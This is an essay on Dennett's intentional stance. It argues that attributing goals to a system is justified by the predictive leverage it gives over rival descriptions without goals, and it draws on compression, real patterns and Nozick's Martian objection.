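# Predictive leverage: Dennett's intentional stance as a reply to goals attributed after the fact

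## The objection that everything has a goal, and Dennett's reply

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a thing will do by ascribing beliefs and goals to it and working out how a rational agent with those beliefs and goals would act. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and defended it at length in his Oxford lecture *True Believers* (1981). Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the full sense of the word, and that there is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than being predictable in this way. Researchers who study agency in animals and machines have adopted the idea, partly because it offers a test for goals that does not require examining the system's internal workings.

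Dennett calls anything whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts an intentional system. He raised an obvious objection to this definition himself, using the lectern in the lecture room as his example. Suppose the lectern is a fully rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all else to remain there. Such an agent would stay put, and the lectern does, so the intentional stance predicts its behaviour without error. If that makes the lectern an intentional system, then everything is one, and the term marks no difference.

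### Why some goal always fits

The trick works just as well on things that move, since it requires only a stretch of behaviour and the freedom to decide afterwards what the behaviour was for. Three terms help to state it exactly. A target is the state or outcome that an observer takes a system to be optimizing for. A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the system prefers. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, including situations that never come up. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from everything the agent has done and observed so far to a distribution over its next action.

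If a utility function assigns 1 to the history that actually took place and 0 to every other history, then the system maximized that function, whatever it did. AI Impacts points out in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that any observed behaviour is therefore consistent with the preferences of a coherent agent. Knowing only that a system optimizes something thus doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

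*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives more concrete examples. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of doing so. A rock can be said to have the goal of rolling down the hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. These goals are gerrymandered, meaning that someone has shaped them after the fact so that the observed behaviour counts as success.

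Contrived goals remain a problem even when the observer has more evidence than a single run. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine a theorist who knows a system's whole policy, including what it would do on inputs it never receives. The theorist looks for a goal and a set of beliefs that would make this policy optimal. Their framework combines the two by pairing an imagined environment, which the system supposedly believes it inhabits, with a success signal that may or may not occur at each step. An ideal agent acts to maximize the probability that success occurs at least once.

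Every system turns out to have at least one reading of this kind. For deterministic policies, those that leave nothing to chance, the result is stronger, because there is always an imagined environment in which that policy is the only optimal one. The construction is almost comically simple. Let the system believe that if it ever departs from exactly what it does in fact do, it will lose all hope of success for good. (A policy that involves chance can be optimal but never uniquely so, since it is a mixture of deterministic policies and each of them would have done as well.)

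This generalises the lectern example. Rocks as well as agents behave in ways that are optimal for some goal, so an observer who wants to separate the two has to consider how useful it is to ascribe the goal. McGregor and colleagues accept this. They see a crucial gap in their own framework because it cannot express Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is far more productive for some systems than for others, and they doubt that anyone would ever find the all-hope-is-lost belief a fruitful explanation of a real agent.

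### Three ways to predict an alarm clock or a chess computer

Dennett judges whether the intentional stance is "more productive" by comparing it with two other strategies. One is the physical stance, in which the predictor works out what a system is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook uses a simple form of it to predict what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Dennett holds that, quantum indeterminacy aside, the physical stance always works in principle, but the calculation is often infeasible in practice.

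Someone taking the design stance ignores most of the physics and assumes that the system will behave as designed. Almost anyone can glance at the outside of an alarm clock and predict when it will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it, or whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. They assume that the alarm will sound at the time it appears to be set for and that the clock will keep running until then. This method covers only designed behaviour. Dennett remarks that one has to go back to physics for a clock pumped full of liquid helium.

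The standard illustration of the intentional stance is a chess computer, which Dennett had already used in 1971 to compare the stances. An opponent could in principle trace the currents through the circuits, or study the program and compute its reply to each move. Most opponents instead assume that the machine wants to win and ask what a good player would do in its place.

In Dennett's account, the predictor first decides to treat the system as rational, then works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. The working rule is to assume it believes all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience so far has made available. The predictor next works out what desires the system ought to have. For people, these start with familiar ones (survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain) and extend to whatever the person believes to be a means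 to those ends. Finally, the predictor works out what an agent with these beliefs and desires should do, and predicts that the system will do it. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances dictate.

To apply the recipe to the chess computer, we assume that it knows where the pieces stand, because it has the position available to it, and that its purpose is to win. Taking the opponent's knight would open a line of play that would lose it a rook, so we predict that it will leave the knight alone. This reasoning doesn't refer to the program and would apply unchanged to a different machine or a human player of similar strength.

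The prediction is often less definite than that. Dennett notes that a typical chess position allows a great many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit. The intentional stance narrows the options but doesn't always identify the move that will be played. It is just as bad at predicting a stock trader's exact orders, but it can still predict quite well that the trader will not buy utilities today.

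The order of the steps matters more than it seems to. We first work out a system's beliefs and desires from its circumstances, then work out its act from those beliefs and desires. We can ascribe odd beliefs and desires, but Dennett asks for a history that explains every false belief and every bizarre desire. For example, someone who falsely believes that there is a snake on the barstool believes it because they seem to see one there.

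### What is wrong with the lectern

Dennett argues that the lectern does not qualify because, when we apply the intentional strategy to it, "we get no predictive power from it that we did not antecedently have". Everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and its beliefs and desires were "tailored" to fit that knowledge in an unprincipled way. But with people, animals and computers, the intentional strategy is often the only practical one, and it gives predictions that no other available method can.

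Applying the recipe to the lectern easily confirms the charge of tailoring. A lectern has no senses, so experience has made no truths available to it. Its supposed belief that it is at the centre of the civilized world is false (Dennett allows that some of the audience may share it), and the lectern has no history that would explain it. Nothing about lecterns implies a desire to remain there either. Someone started with the lectern's behaviour and worked backwards to a belief and desire that would produce it.

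Dennett presents the two complaints as if they were one, but a goal ascription can have either fault without the other.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) borrows the example of a falling stone from Dennett's later work. If someone says, before letting go of the stone, that it wants to reach the ground, the prediction is correct and the goal was not fitted to the fall afterwards. But the goal doesn't explain why the path is a parabola and not some other curve. Attributing the goal is still useless, because Newtonian physics already gives the whole trajectory with less trouble.

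For the opposite case, suppose an analyst has a year of one trader's orders and explains each awkward purchase by adding a desire, such as a fondness for shipping companies in March or a dislike of round numbers that lapses on Fridays. With enough of these desires, the account fits the year's record more closely than any account without goals, but only because the analyst tailored it to that record. It is no help in predicting the trader's orders on the first trading day of the next year.

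So each fault needs its own test. For the stone, we compare the goal ascription with a rival description, one that explains the same behaviour without goals. The ascription's predictive leverage is the information or computation it saves over the best rival description at a given accuracy, and the stone's desire for the ground saves none. For the trader, we use held-out prediction, which tests the hypothesis on behaviour that wasn't used to choose it. This is less strict than banning goals fitted to known behaviour. A detective nearly always infers a motive after the deed, and that motive can be sound if it goes on to predict what the suspect does next.

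The lectern easily passes the second of these tests. If we attribute to it a desire to stay at the centre of the world, we can predict its behaviour tomorrow and every day after that, as long as nobody pushes it. Held-out prediction alone therefore can't exclude the lectern, even though the desire was chosen to fit its behaviour. On an ordinary day, the rival description "it is a heavy object and will stay where it is" disqualifies it, because that description predicts the same thing without attributing a mind to it.

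The utility function that assigns 1 to the actual history is a worse case. Nobody can write it down until the history is over, so it can't be used to predict any of it. It doesn't shorten the description afterwards either, because it contains the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The essay *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* states that such a function is as long as the direct description of the behaviour plus a constant. A real goal can be much shorter than the behaviour it accounts for, and a complicated set of conditional rules may reduce to a couple of lines about what the system is after. This shortening depends on what Dennett calls a real pattern, a regularity that lets someone describe the data in fewer bits than listing them item by item.

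### What the reply leaves open

Dennett anticipated the objection that if the lectern differs from a person only because people are hard to predict without the intentional stance, then the difference seems to lie in the limits of the predictor. An engineer can understand a thermostat without attributing goals to it, and sufficiently clever Martian physicists might be able to predict us the same way. He replies that we are free to choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would succeed if we did is "perfectly objective".

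Not everyone who uses the test agrees. Abel and colleagues hold that an observer has to bring in some outside principle before calling a goal meaningful. They count Dennett's appeal to usefulness as one of several such principles and regard the choice among them as arbitrary. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every proposed measure shows only how well some formal model fits the system.

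Once someone has fixed the rival description, the information the predictor may use and the scoring method, whether attributing a goal gives better predictions is no longer a matter of opinion. The critics' objection therefore applies more narrowly, to how those choices are made. The objectivity Dennett claims would be worth little if small, equally reasonable changes to the choices reversed the verdict on a chess computer, but their arbitrariness would hardly matter if the verdict stayed the same under all such changes. *True Believers* does not settle whether it would, because it never states the test in enough detail to run it.

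Testing whether attributing a goal adds predictive power requires first deciding how to measure that power. The goal might reduce errors, shorten the description, or let the predictor skip a long calculation, and improving one of these can worsen another. A chess player who predicts a program's moves by assuming it wants to win does far less work than someone simulating the program, but will sometimes predict the wrong move where the simulation would predict the right one. Whether the goal gives the better prediction depends on the measure used, and also on whether the program was a fair comparison.

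We also need to decide how much credit a forecast deserves for partial success, such as narrowing thirty legal moves to six, and how to treat blunders, since a clumsy agent with a goal may look much like a system with none. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) distinguishes which goal a system is optimizing from the extent to which it can be seen as optimizing any goal, two things that are easy to confuse here.

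The result of a predictive test also depends on which observations are held out. The same lectern in the same room tomorrow barely counts as new data, and a test that requires nothing harder to predict would attribute goals to many pieces of furniture. Even a demanding test may not decide between two goals. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how an observer could tell a player who wants to win a tennis match from one who wants to win it by a certain margin, or a mouse that wants this piece of cheese from one that wants to stave off hunger. In many circumstances, both goals in each pair would lead to the same acts.

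Even if a goal passes every test, the question remains what we can infer from it about the inside of the system. Dennett separates two empirical claims. He regards the first, that beliefs and desires pick out a real pattern in what people do, as confirmed beyond serious doubt. He thinks some version of the second, that a roughly matching pattern in the brain produces the pattern in behavior, is likely but far from assured.

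## When a description of behaviour captures a real pattern

The phrase "predictive leverage" comes from Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991), a paper about whether beliefs and desires really exist. Dennett compares them to centres of gravity, which are abstract points that help physicists represent real forces. An exact definition isn't enough to give an abstract object this status. His "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, is as well defined as any centre of gravity, but no science has a use for it. A gerrymandered target can likewise be well defined but useless.

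People ascribe beliefs and desires for many reasons, including sympathy, but Dennett treats prediction as central. Prediction only works if the thing predicted has some order, so he asks when a pattern in data is real and when it is merely apparent. He answers first for black and white dots, where everyone can agree on the facts.

### Counting the bits in a bar code

Dennett printed six rectangles of dots, which he calls frames A to F. Each has ten rows of ninety dots. The program that made them alternated ten black dots with ten white along each row, producing five black bars, but random noise altered some of the dots. Frame D is almost perfect. Frames A and C have 25% noise, though the bars are still easy to see, and frame F looks like pure static.

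Suppose we have to send one of these frames to someone who must reproduce it exactly. The crudest method is the bit map, which gives the colour of every dot in turn. It takes 900 bits and works for any arrangement of dots. Frame D can be sent in a shorter message that gives the rule for the bars and then lists the few dots that break it. Dennett holds that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He takes the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no program much shorter than the series can produce it.

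We can work out how much the rule saves. Let p be the fraction of dots that break it. The message has to identify those dots, and the efficient way is to agree beforehand on a numbered catalogue of every possible set of exceptions, then send the number of the right set. That number takes about 900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) is the binary entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The binary entropy is the average number of bits per dot needed to specify whether a dot follows the rule. It is 0 when every dot follows the rule and reaches its maximum of 1 when half of them do, because the rule then doesn't help predict any dot's colour.

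| Noise rate | Dots that break the rule | Bits for the exceptions, using the catalogue | Bits for the exceptions, listing each dot's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 90 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 900 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 2,250 |
| 33% | 297 | 823 | 2,970 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 4,500 |

Stating the rule takes a few dozen more bits. At 25% noise, using the bars still shortens the message by about 170 bits before we count the rule. At 50% noise, the bars don't shorten it at all, so adding the rule makes the message slightly longer than the bit map.

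The last column gives the results for the more obvious code, which lists the exceptions. Dennett describes frame D as bars with the exception of "dots 57, 88" and so on, and each of those numbers takes 10 bits. This works for nine exceptions, but at 25% noise the list is two and a half times as long as the bit map, and anyone using this code would conclude that frames A and C contain no pattern. So a failure to compress data may only mean that we chose a poor code. We can't rule this out by searching harder, because no general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary series and confirm that it is the shortest.

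Frame F is an example. Its noise came from a computer's "random number generator", and Dennett points out in a footnote that such generators are short programs whose output only looks random. A brief message giving the program and its starting value would be enough to reproduce the frame. By Dennett's own criterion, the frame therefore contains a real pattern, although the pattern has little to do with bars and no human could see it.

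Describing behaviour in terms of a goal gives predictive leverage to the extent that the description is shorter than its best rival. We can show that it is shorter than every rival anyone has thought of, but there may always be a still shorter one that nobody has found. A claim of leverage therefore remains open to revision even when we have all the data.

The amount of data matters too. Suppose that the rule for the bars takes 50 bits to state and that the noise rate is 40%. In a frame of 900 dots, the bars save only 26 bits, so using the rule makes the whole description longer. In a frame of 9,000 dots printed by the same process, they save 261 bits, and the whole description gets shorter. Similarly, an animal or a program that we have watched for only five minutes may have a goal that doesn't yet shorten the description of what it did.

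Ordinary compression software behaves much as the arithmetic predicts. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse took six images with increasing amounts of noise, each 65 kilobytes uncompressed. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces them with their compressed sizes, which are 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes, from the cleanest image to the noisiest.

### Why a short name saves nothing

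Dennett says in another footnote that a frame's name has to belong to a general system, one that could have named any frame. This rules out saving almost 900 bits by sending only the letter "F", the name one of the frames already has. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames of 900 dots, so giving each a different name requires names up to 900 bits long.

A general system can still give short names to a few frames. But there are fewer than 2⁸⁹⁰ names shorter than 890 bits, so fewer than one frame in a thousand can have one. We learn something about a frame from its short name if we fixed the system before seeing the frame, but not if we chose the system afterwards, because we could then have given the shortest name to any frame.

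The same trick can be tried with goals. Someone could shorten the utility function that rewards only the actual history by calling it "goal G" and saying that the system pursues G. But the listener can't predict anything from the name without its definition, which contains the entire history, so we have to count the definition as part of the description. "Checkmate" also needs a definition, but the same one applies to every game and every player, so its added length is shared across a great deal of behaviour.

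### Two gamblers and the same dots

Few predictions need to be exact. Dennett notes that we sometimes want every dot, sometimes only the information that the frame is "bar code with 25% noise", and sometimes just the bars. The second description takes very few bits because it leaves out where the noise falls. But by that standard, even a frame of pure noise can be described briefly as "random dots, half of them black". Discussing Dennett's argument, the Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that randomness is easy to compress if we only have to reproduce its statistics, since anyone can model a coin toss by tossing a coin. We therefore have to hold the required accuracy fixed when we compare two descriptions, or the vaguer one will always look more efficient.

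Dennett illustrates the choice between accuracy and simplicity with two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones bets on a simple pattern of bars and allows for frequent errors. Brown has found further regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so his predictions take more work but are wrong only about 5% of the time. Brown claims his pattern is more real than Jones's. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, perhaps richer, because his method is so simple that he can place many more bets.

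Suppose Jones is wrong about 33% of the dots and both men bet a dollar at a time at even odds. Jones then makes an average of 34 cents a bet and Brown 90 cents, so Jones earns more if he can place three bets in the time Brown takes to work out one. If we count bits instead, Jones's pattern saves 0.085 bits per dot and Brown's saves 0.71, more than eight times as much.

Both ways of counting correspond to a kind of gambling. If each man stakes the share of his capital that makes it grow fastest in the long run, the number of bits he saves per dot equals the number of times his money doubles per bet. Jones's money doubles about once every twelve bets and Brown's about once every bet and a half, so Jones would have to bet more than eight times as often as Brown to keep up. Whether the simple pattern is the better choice depends on what the gamblers gain from a correct prediction and what they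 spend to get it.

Dennett thinks both patterns are real because both gamblers do better than chance. The choice between them depends on such things as how dangerous errors are and how much effort the predictor can spare. Evolution has produced similar trade-offs. An insect-eating bird tracks individual insects, while an anteater treats the ants in an area as a mass and averages over them. Scientists likewise use Newton's mechanics for everyday engineering, although Einstein's is more accurate.

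An observer may choose between Jones's pattern and Brown's according to taste, but taste doesn't affect whether bets based on a pattern win. Astrology describes an elaborate system of patterns in human affairs, and many people find it convincing. Dennett observes that no one has ever got rich by betting on those patterns, "but only by selling the patterns to others".

The bets also add prediction to the criterion, since Jones and Brown are betting on a dot that neither has seen, while compression concerns data we already have. If a code fixed in advance shortens a long series by hundreds of bits, we can be confident that the series isn't a run of coin tosses, but we can't conclude that the process behind it will continue as before.

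### What a goal saves in a game of chess

We can measure the predictive value of the intentional stance in bits. Dennett estimates that it can usually eliminate only ninety percent of a chess player's legal moves. If all the legal moves were equally likely beforehand, identifying the one played then takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, fewer bits. With thirty legal moves, for example, it takes 4.9 bits, and with three left it takes 1.6. Over a forty-move game, attributing the goal of winning to one player shortens the description of that player's moves by about 133 bits.

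This figure is lower if the player only usually chooses a shortlisted move. Suppose the player chooses one of the three shortlisted moves nine times in ten and any of the other twenty-seven the rest of the time. The description now has to include which of these happened, and the average saving falls to about 2.5 bits a move. Blunders reduce a goal's leverage gradually, as noise does with the bars, and the leverage vanishes only when the shortlist does no better than three moves picked at random.

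So far we have not counted the bits needed to describe the goal. "It wants to win" is a short sentence, but to draw up a shortlist of moves from it, we also need a way to tell good moves from bad ones. Suppose that a program for doing this takes 10,000 bits to write down. If the shortlist saves 3.3 bits a move, the total saving matches the length of the program after about 3,000 moves, or seventy-five games of forty moves each.

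Human predictors rarely notice how much space it would take to write down the knowledge they rely on, because they already know how to play chess and can use that knowledge on every opponent. They can also reuse their more general knowledge of how people pursue what they want. But an oddly specific desire, such as the stock trader's supposed fondness for shipping companies in March, applies to only a few orders, and it has to shorten the description of those orders by more than the space needed to state it. If it explains just one awkward purchase, we would save space by recording the purchase instead.

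A baseline that treats all thirty legal moves as equally likely overstates how much knowing the opponent's goal improves prediction, because some kinds of move are more common than others. A forecaster who knew only those frequencies would already save part of the 3.3 bits, so only the rest could be attributed to knowing the goal.

Attributing a goal can save computation as well as bits. Dennett remarks that anyone can predict that a man will duck if you throw a brick at him, but nobody could ever predict it by tracing the photons from the brick to his eye and the signals from his optic nerve to his muscles. The goal saves mostly computation here. In a deterministic world, the laws and the starting state together describe everything that will happen, and that description may be short, so there may be few bits left for a goal to save. But it would take far too long to work out the man's movements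 from it. The compression that Dennett calls "stupendous", for a chess computer built inside a simple simulated world, is also a saving in computation.

The shift from saving length to saving computation is easy to miss in the dot patterns, because their short description is also quick to use. With people and chess computers, the shortest description may be the slowest to use, so attributing a goal can save a great deal of computation without shortening the description.

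### Is compression enough?

A year of hourly readings of the lectern's position compresses extremely well, because "it did not move" replaces thousands of entries. The lectern's immobility is therefore a real pattern. But "it wants to stay where it is" replaces the same entries and is almost as short, so it is also far more efficient than the bit map, the item-by-item listing. If attributing a goal only required a description more efficient than the bit map, the lectern would have a goal. The bit map is the weakest possible baseline. Comparing a description with it is enough to tell patterns from noise, but doesn't show whether a pattern has anything to do with goals.

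In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter definition, which McAllister quotes and criticises in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026). A real pattern must be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about things nobody has yet observed. It must also encode some data more efficiently than the bit map does, and there must be no simpler real pattern that can predict the same data. Ladyman and Ross measure simplicity by logical depth, which is roughly the number of steps a computer needs to produce the data from the shortest program for it, so their definition takes account of computation as well as length.

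The added conditions address both faults we found in contrived goals. They exclude the desires attributed to the lectern and the stone, because a simpler description predicts their behaviour just as well, and they exclude the trader's long list of whims, because the list can't be projected to new cases.

McAllister objects that this definition allows only one real pattern in each set of data, which is far too few. Oceanographers find several patterns in measurements of sea height. The Earth's rotation makes the surface about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles. Variations in gravity make it some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, and local causes make it differ by 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal.

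Ladyman and Ross require only that a pattern predict some data that no simpler pattern can. We can't learn anything about the two ends of the canal from the Earth's rotation, so both patterns can qualify. Similarly, a woman's wish to win a match and her wish to spare a sore knee can each explain shots that the other can't. The reading above would be a problem for goals, because people usually pursue several at once.

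McAllister's main argument is more radical. Any set of data is the sum of any pattern you like and a remainder, which we can call noise. A pattern that "fails" on new data is still there, with more noise than before, and any limit on how much noise to allow would be arbitrary. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are. This conclusion about the dot frames parallels the claim that everything has a goal.

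The bar code suggests an answer. We can find bars in frame F, or in any frame, if we treat half the dots as exceptions. But listing those exceptions takes 900 bits, as many as we would need without the bars. The limit on noise is the point where the pattern stops saving bits, which is set by arithmetic rather than preference. McAllister is asking which patterns correspond to distinct causes in the world, and we may well be unable to learn that from compression. Someone who only wants to know whether a goal helps with prediction can use the compression test without answering McAllister's question.

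Another of McAllister's arguments is harder to dismiss. One cause can contribute the same pattern to two experiments in which the other influences differ. That pattern may give the shortest description of the data in the first experiment, while in the second the other influences make a spurious pattern give a shorter one, even though the original cause operates as before. How much a pattern compresses the data therefore depends on the other influences as well as on the pattern's cause. If a chess program has a faulty display that garbles half its moves, it may be aiming at checkmate as steadily as ever, but attributing that goal to it will save us fewer bits in describing the moves we see. Low leverage in one setting is thus weak evidence that a system has no goal.

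One remedy is to look at more than one kind of evidence. Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, observes that scientists accept an object as real when independent kinds of measurement converge on it. The last doubters accepted atoms after different methods had given the same figure for Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard quantity of a substance. Dennett's frames don't allow this kind of check, because the dots are the only data.

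According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary of *Really Real Patterns* (2021), Millhouse's own amendment is about the interpretation that comes before any compression. He argues that the more complicated the interpretation needed to find a pattern, the less likely the pattern is to be real. His example is a group of researchers who put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and found a signal in its brain that correlated with social perspective-taking. They did it to warn neuroscientists how easily processing scanner data into a brain map can create a pattern.

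According to Geometry Matters, Millhouse considers an interpretation simple when the physical states it groups under one label resemble each other and differ from the states it groups under another. We could interpret the positions of a rolling rock as the moves of a brilliant chess game, for instance, but only with a table that matches each position to a move solely to make the game come out well. The moves would then compress very well as the play of someone who wants to win, but all the information would be in the table. Millhouse's proposal extends the footnote about proper names, since we now have to count the information needed to translate the behaviour into the terms of the goal as well as the information needed to define the goal.

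The American philosopher John Haugeland argued that recognising a chess piece or a diagonal move is objective only in combination with what he calls constitutive skills. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains these as the ability to tell whether things accord with the standards that govern them, which for chess are the rules. Someone who can recognise chess moves must also be able to notice an illegal one.

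For goals, the standard is what a rational agent with the goal would do, and the system must be able to fall short of it. A chess player who wants to win can make a recognisable blunder. The utility function that assigns 1 to whatever happened fails this condition, because no behaviour could count as a mistake. But describing the falling stone as wanting to reach the ground meets the condition, since the stone can land on a ledge instead. To reject that description, we still have to compare it with one that doesn't mention goals.

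## Which description without goals has to be beaten

Whether attributing a goal to something saves work depends on the description we would otherwise use. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground saves no work compared with using Newton's laws, but it would save an enormous amount compared with tracking every atom in the stone.

### From a stone to a person

An electrician once explained to Dennett how to protect an underground water pump from lightning. The electrician said that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground, but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best path, so you protect the pump by making a better path more obvious. The advice is sound, and modelling the air between the cloud and the pump would take too long to be useful. But "a discharge usually follows the path that conducts best" is just as short and leads to the same lightning rod. Saying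 that lightning gets tricked accounts for the strikes that take another path, but doesn't help us predict them.

A thermostat is closer to the borderline. Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is off, and fewer desires. From these we can predict when it will turn on the boiler. We can predict the same thing from the rule that its switch closes when the sensor reads below 20 degrees and opens when it reads above 20. The two descriptions are about equally long, so the goal has no leverage for anyone who knows the rule.

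The comparison becomes harder if we want to predict the room's temperature as well as the switch. Abel and colleagues point out that an observer can draw the boundary around a thermostat in several ways, so we could include the boiler and the room. We can then use "It wants the room at 20 degrees" to predict tomorrow's temperature without knowing the weather or who will leave a window open. To predict it from the switch rule, we would also have to work out the flow of heat. But we can again leave out the goal, by saying that the room stays near 20 degrees unless the boiler can't keep up. The goal then saves us no work, but only because someone thought of this other description.

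*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) also denies that a thermostat is a true agent, but on the grounds that it merely reacts and has no internal dynamics that would let it evaluate alternatives. That may be right, but the predictive test reaches the same verdict without examining the thermostat's internal workings, because a one-line rule predicts its behavior as well as attributing a goal to it does.

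For a chess computer, the competing description without goals is its program. Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. This is true of predictions made by hand, but anyone with a copy of the program can run it to find out the move.

We can estimate how many moves the goal gives a shorter description for than the program does. The previous section allowed 10,000 bits for a method of picking out good moves, plus about 1.6 bits per move to say which of three shortlisted moves the machine played. Suppose the program takes a million bits and determines every move exactly. The goal then gives the shorter description for about the first 625,000 moves, or more than 15,000 games. After that the program is shorter, and the goal is useful only because it is quicker to apply.

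Nobody has a program they could run to predict what a person will do. Dennett imagines the US secretary of state announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. We can predict that the president will confer with the cabinet and relieve him of his duties pending investigation, that reporters will write about it, and that people will send letters to the editor about the reports. The example is a good one because the event is unparalleled, so it also weakens a rival that Dennett doesn't discuss, a table of what usually happened in the past. Such a table would have no entry for this announcement, though it might have entries for ordinary resignations and scandals.

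### Nozick's Martians

In his first paper on the subject, Dennett held that whether something counts as an intentional system depends on the observer and on how the observer makes predictions. The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked what follows if the observer is much cleverer than we are. Suppose Martians arrive who find us as simple as engineers find thermostats. They see Wall Street as moving particles rather than as brokers and bids. Using physics alone, they can calculate days in advance which ink marks will appear on the tape that records the closing Dow Jones average. They can predict everything we do without attributing a belief or a goal to anyone.

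McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, point out that this objection comes from Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern, which is that we can predict it at least as well without the intentional stance. The Martians can predict us at least as well without it, so by the same reasoning we are not believers as far as they are concerned. Our having beliefs, which looked like a fact about us, would then be a fact about the observer's limits. Dennett regards this conclusion as intolerable, and in *True Believers* he admits that his presentation had sometimes encouraged it.

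He replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. They could predict the exact motions of the fingers and vocal cords of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, without seeing that countless other motions, by countless other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Similarly, Dennett says, nobody understands an internal combustion engine without realising that various devices could go in the spark plug's socket and do the same job.

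The example works against a Martian who calculates only what will actually happen. But beings with this much computing power could also calculate what would have happened if the finger movements had been different. They could find that many different movements have the same effect on the market, and give that class of movements a name. They would then have described the pattern without mentioning beliefs or desires. The spark plug shows that such a pattern need not involve goals, because many devices can replace it and none of them has desires. Dennett has shown that a particle-by-particle account leaves out higher-level patterns, but not yet that describing them requires goals.

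He comes closer to showing this when he adds that, at some points in social life, what people do next depends only on whether they believe or desire a certain thing, whatever their other similarities or differences. If so, we can describe the people who share that belief or desire in physical terms only by listing them.

Dennett then describes a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She asks the caller whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that a car will stop on the drive within the hour and two people will get out, one holding a paper bag with a bottle in it. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian, who makes the same prediction but has to calculate much more, including the braking at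 an intersection five miles away that keeps the car from hitting another.

A member of the Oxford audience objected that the Martian could include the human in the calculation, and so would not be surprised by what the human said. Dennett conceded this in a footnote, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that a machine with so little information about the car could produce a true sentence about where the car would go.

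McGregor and Chrisley have a better objection. Suppose the human looks at a rugged slope, sees nothing on which a rock could get stuck, and predicts that a rolling rock will cross a line painted halfway down. A Martian who can only calculate forward, bounce by bounce, would find this just as miraculous. This puzzlement comes from the arbitrary assumption that the Martian never reasons from where things usually end up. The rock has no beliefs or desires, so the puzzlement can't be a sign of them.

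The contest shows that the human needed much less information than the Martian used, which both of them could check, but not that attributing a goal is the only way to need less. For the rock, the rule "things roll downhill unless something stops them" saves as much information as a goal would. A similar rule for Mrs Gardner's caller is harder to find. We might try "people who telephone home arrive soon afterwards", but then we need another rule for the wine, another for the boss, and yet another when she asks for bread.

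Dennett himself also points out a flaw in the story. A Martian who bets against a human already treats that human as having beliefs and a desire to win. Dennett concludes that any beings who observe, theorise and communicate must regard themselves as intentional systems, so the Martians can't lack the concept. This seems right, but it shows only that they could apply the concept to us, and Nozick asked whether they would gain anything by doing so.

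Dennett's remaining reply is that we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but its success is an objective matter. A forum essay, *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, interprets him as saying that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, but that how well the intentional stance models the system from a given observer's point of view is an objective fact.

When Dennett answers the Martians, he seems to use "success" to mean how often predictions come true, which doesn't depend on who makes them. But predictions about the lectern always come true. To exclude it, he needs "success" to mean instead how much the predictions improve on what we could have predicted anyway, and that does depend on the observer.

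We can repair the reply by specifying the observer in the claim. Whether a goal saves a human predictor an enormous amount of calculation doesn't depend on who considers the question, and the Martians could confirm that it does by studying human predictors. Nozick is still right that leverage is relative, since the same goal may save the Martians no calculation. But how much leverage a goal gives an observer with particular abilities is a matter of fact, just as it is a matter of fact which shelves a particular child can reach.

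### A chess player on a grid

Dennett has an example in which anyone can predict as his Martians do, by calculating from the physical rules. It is the mathematician John Horton Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. Time advances in ticks, and a cell's state at the next tick depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on now. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell will be on. Otherwise it will be off.

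That is the entire physics of this world, without exceptions. It fits in a table of eighteen one-bit entries, one for each combination of a cell's current state and its number of live neighbors, from zero to eight. Anyone who knows the starting arrangement and is patient enough to keep applying the table can predict every later arrangement exactly.

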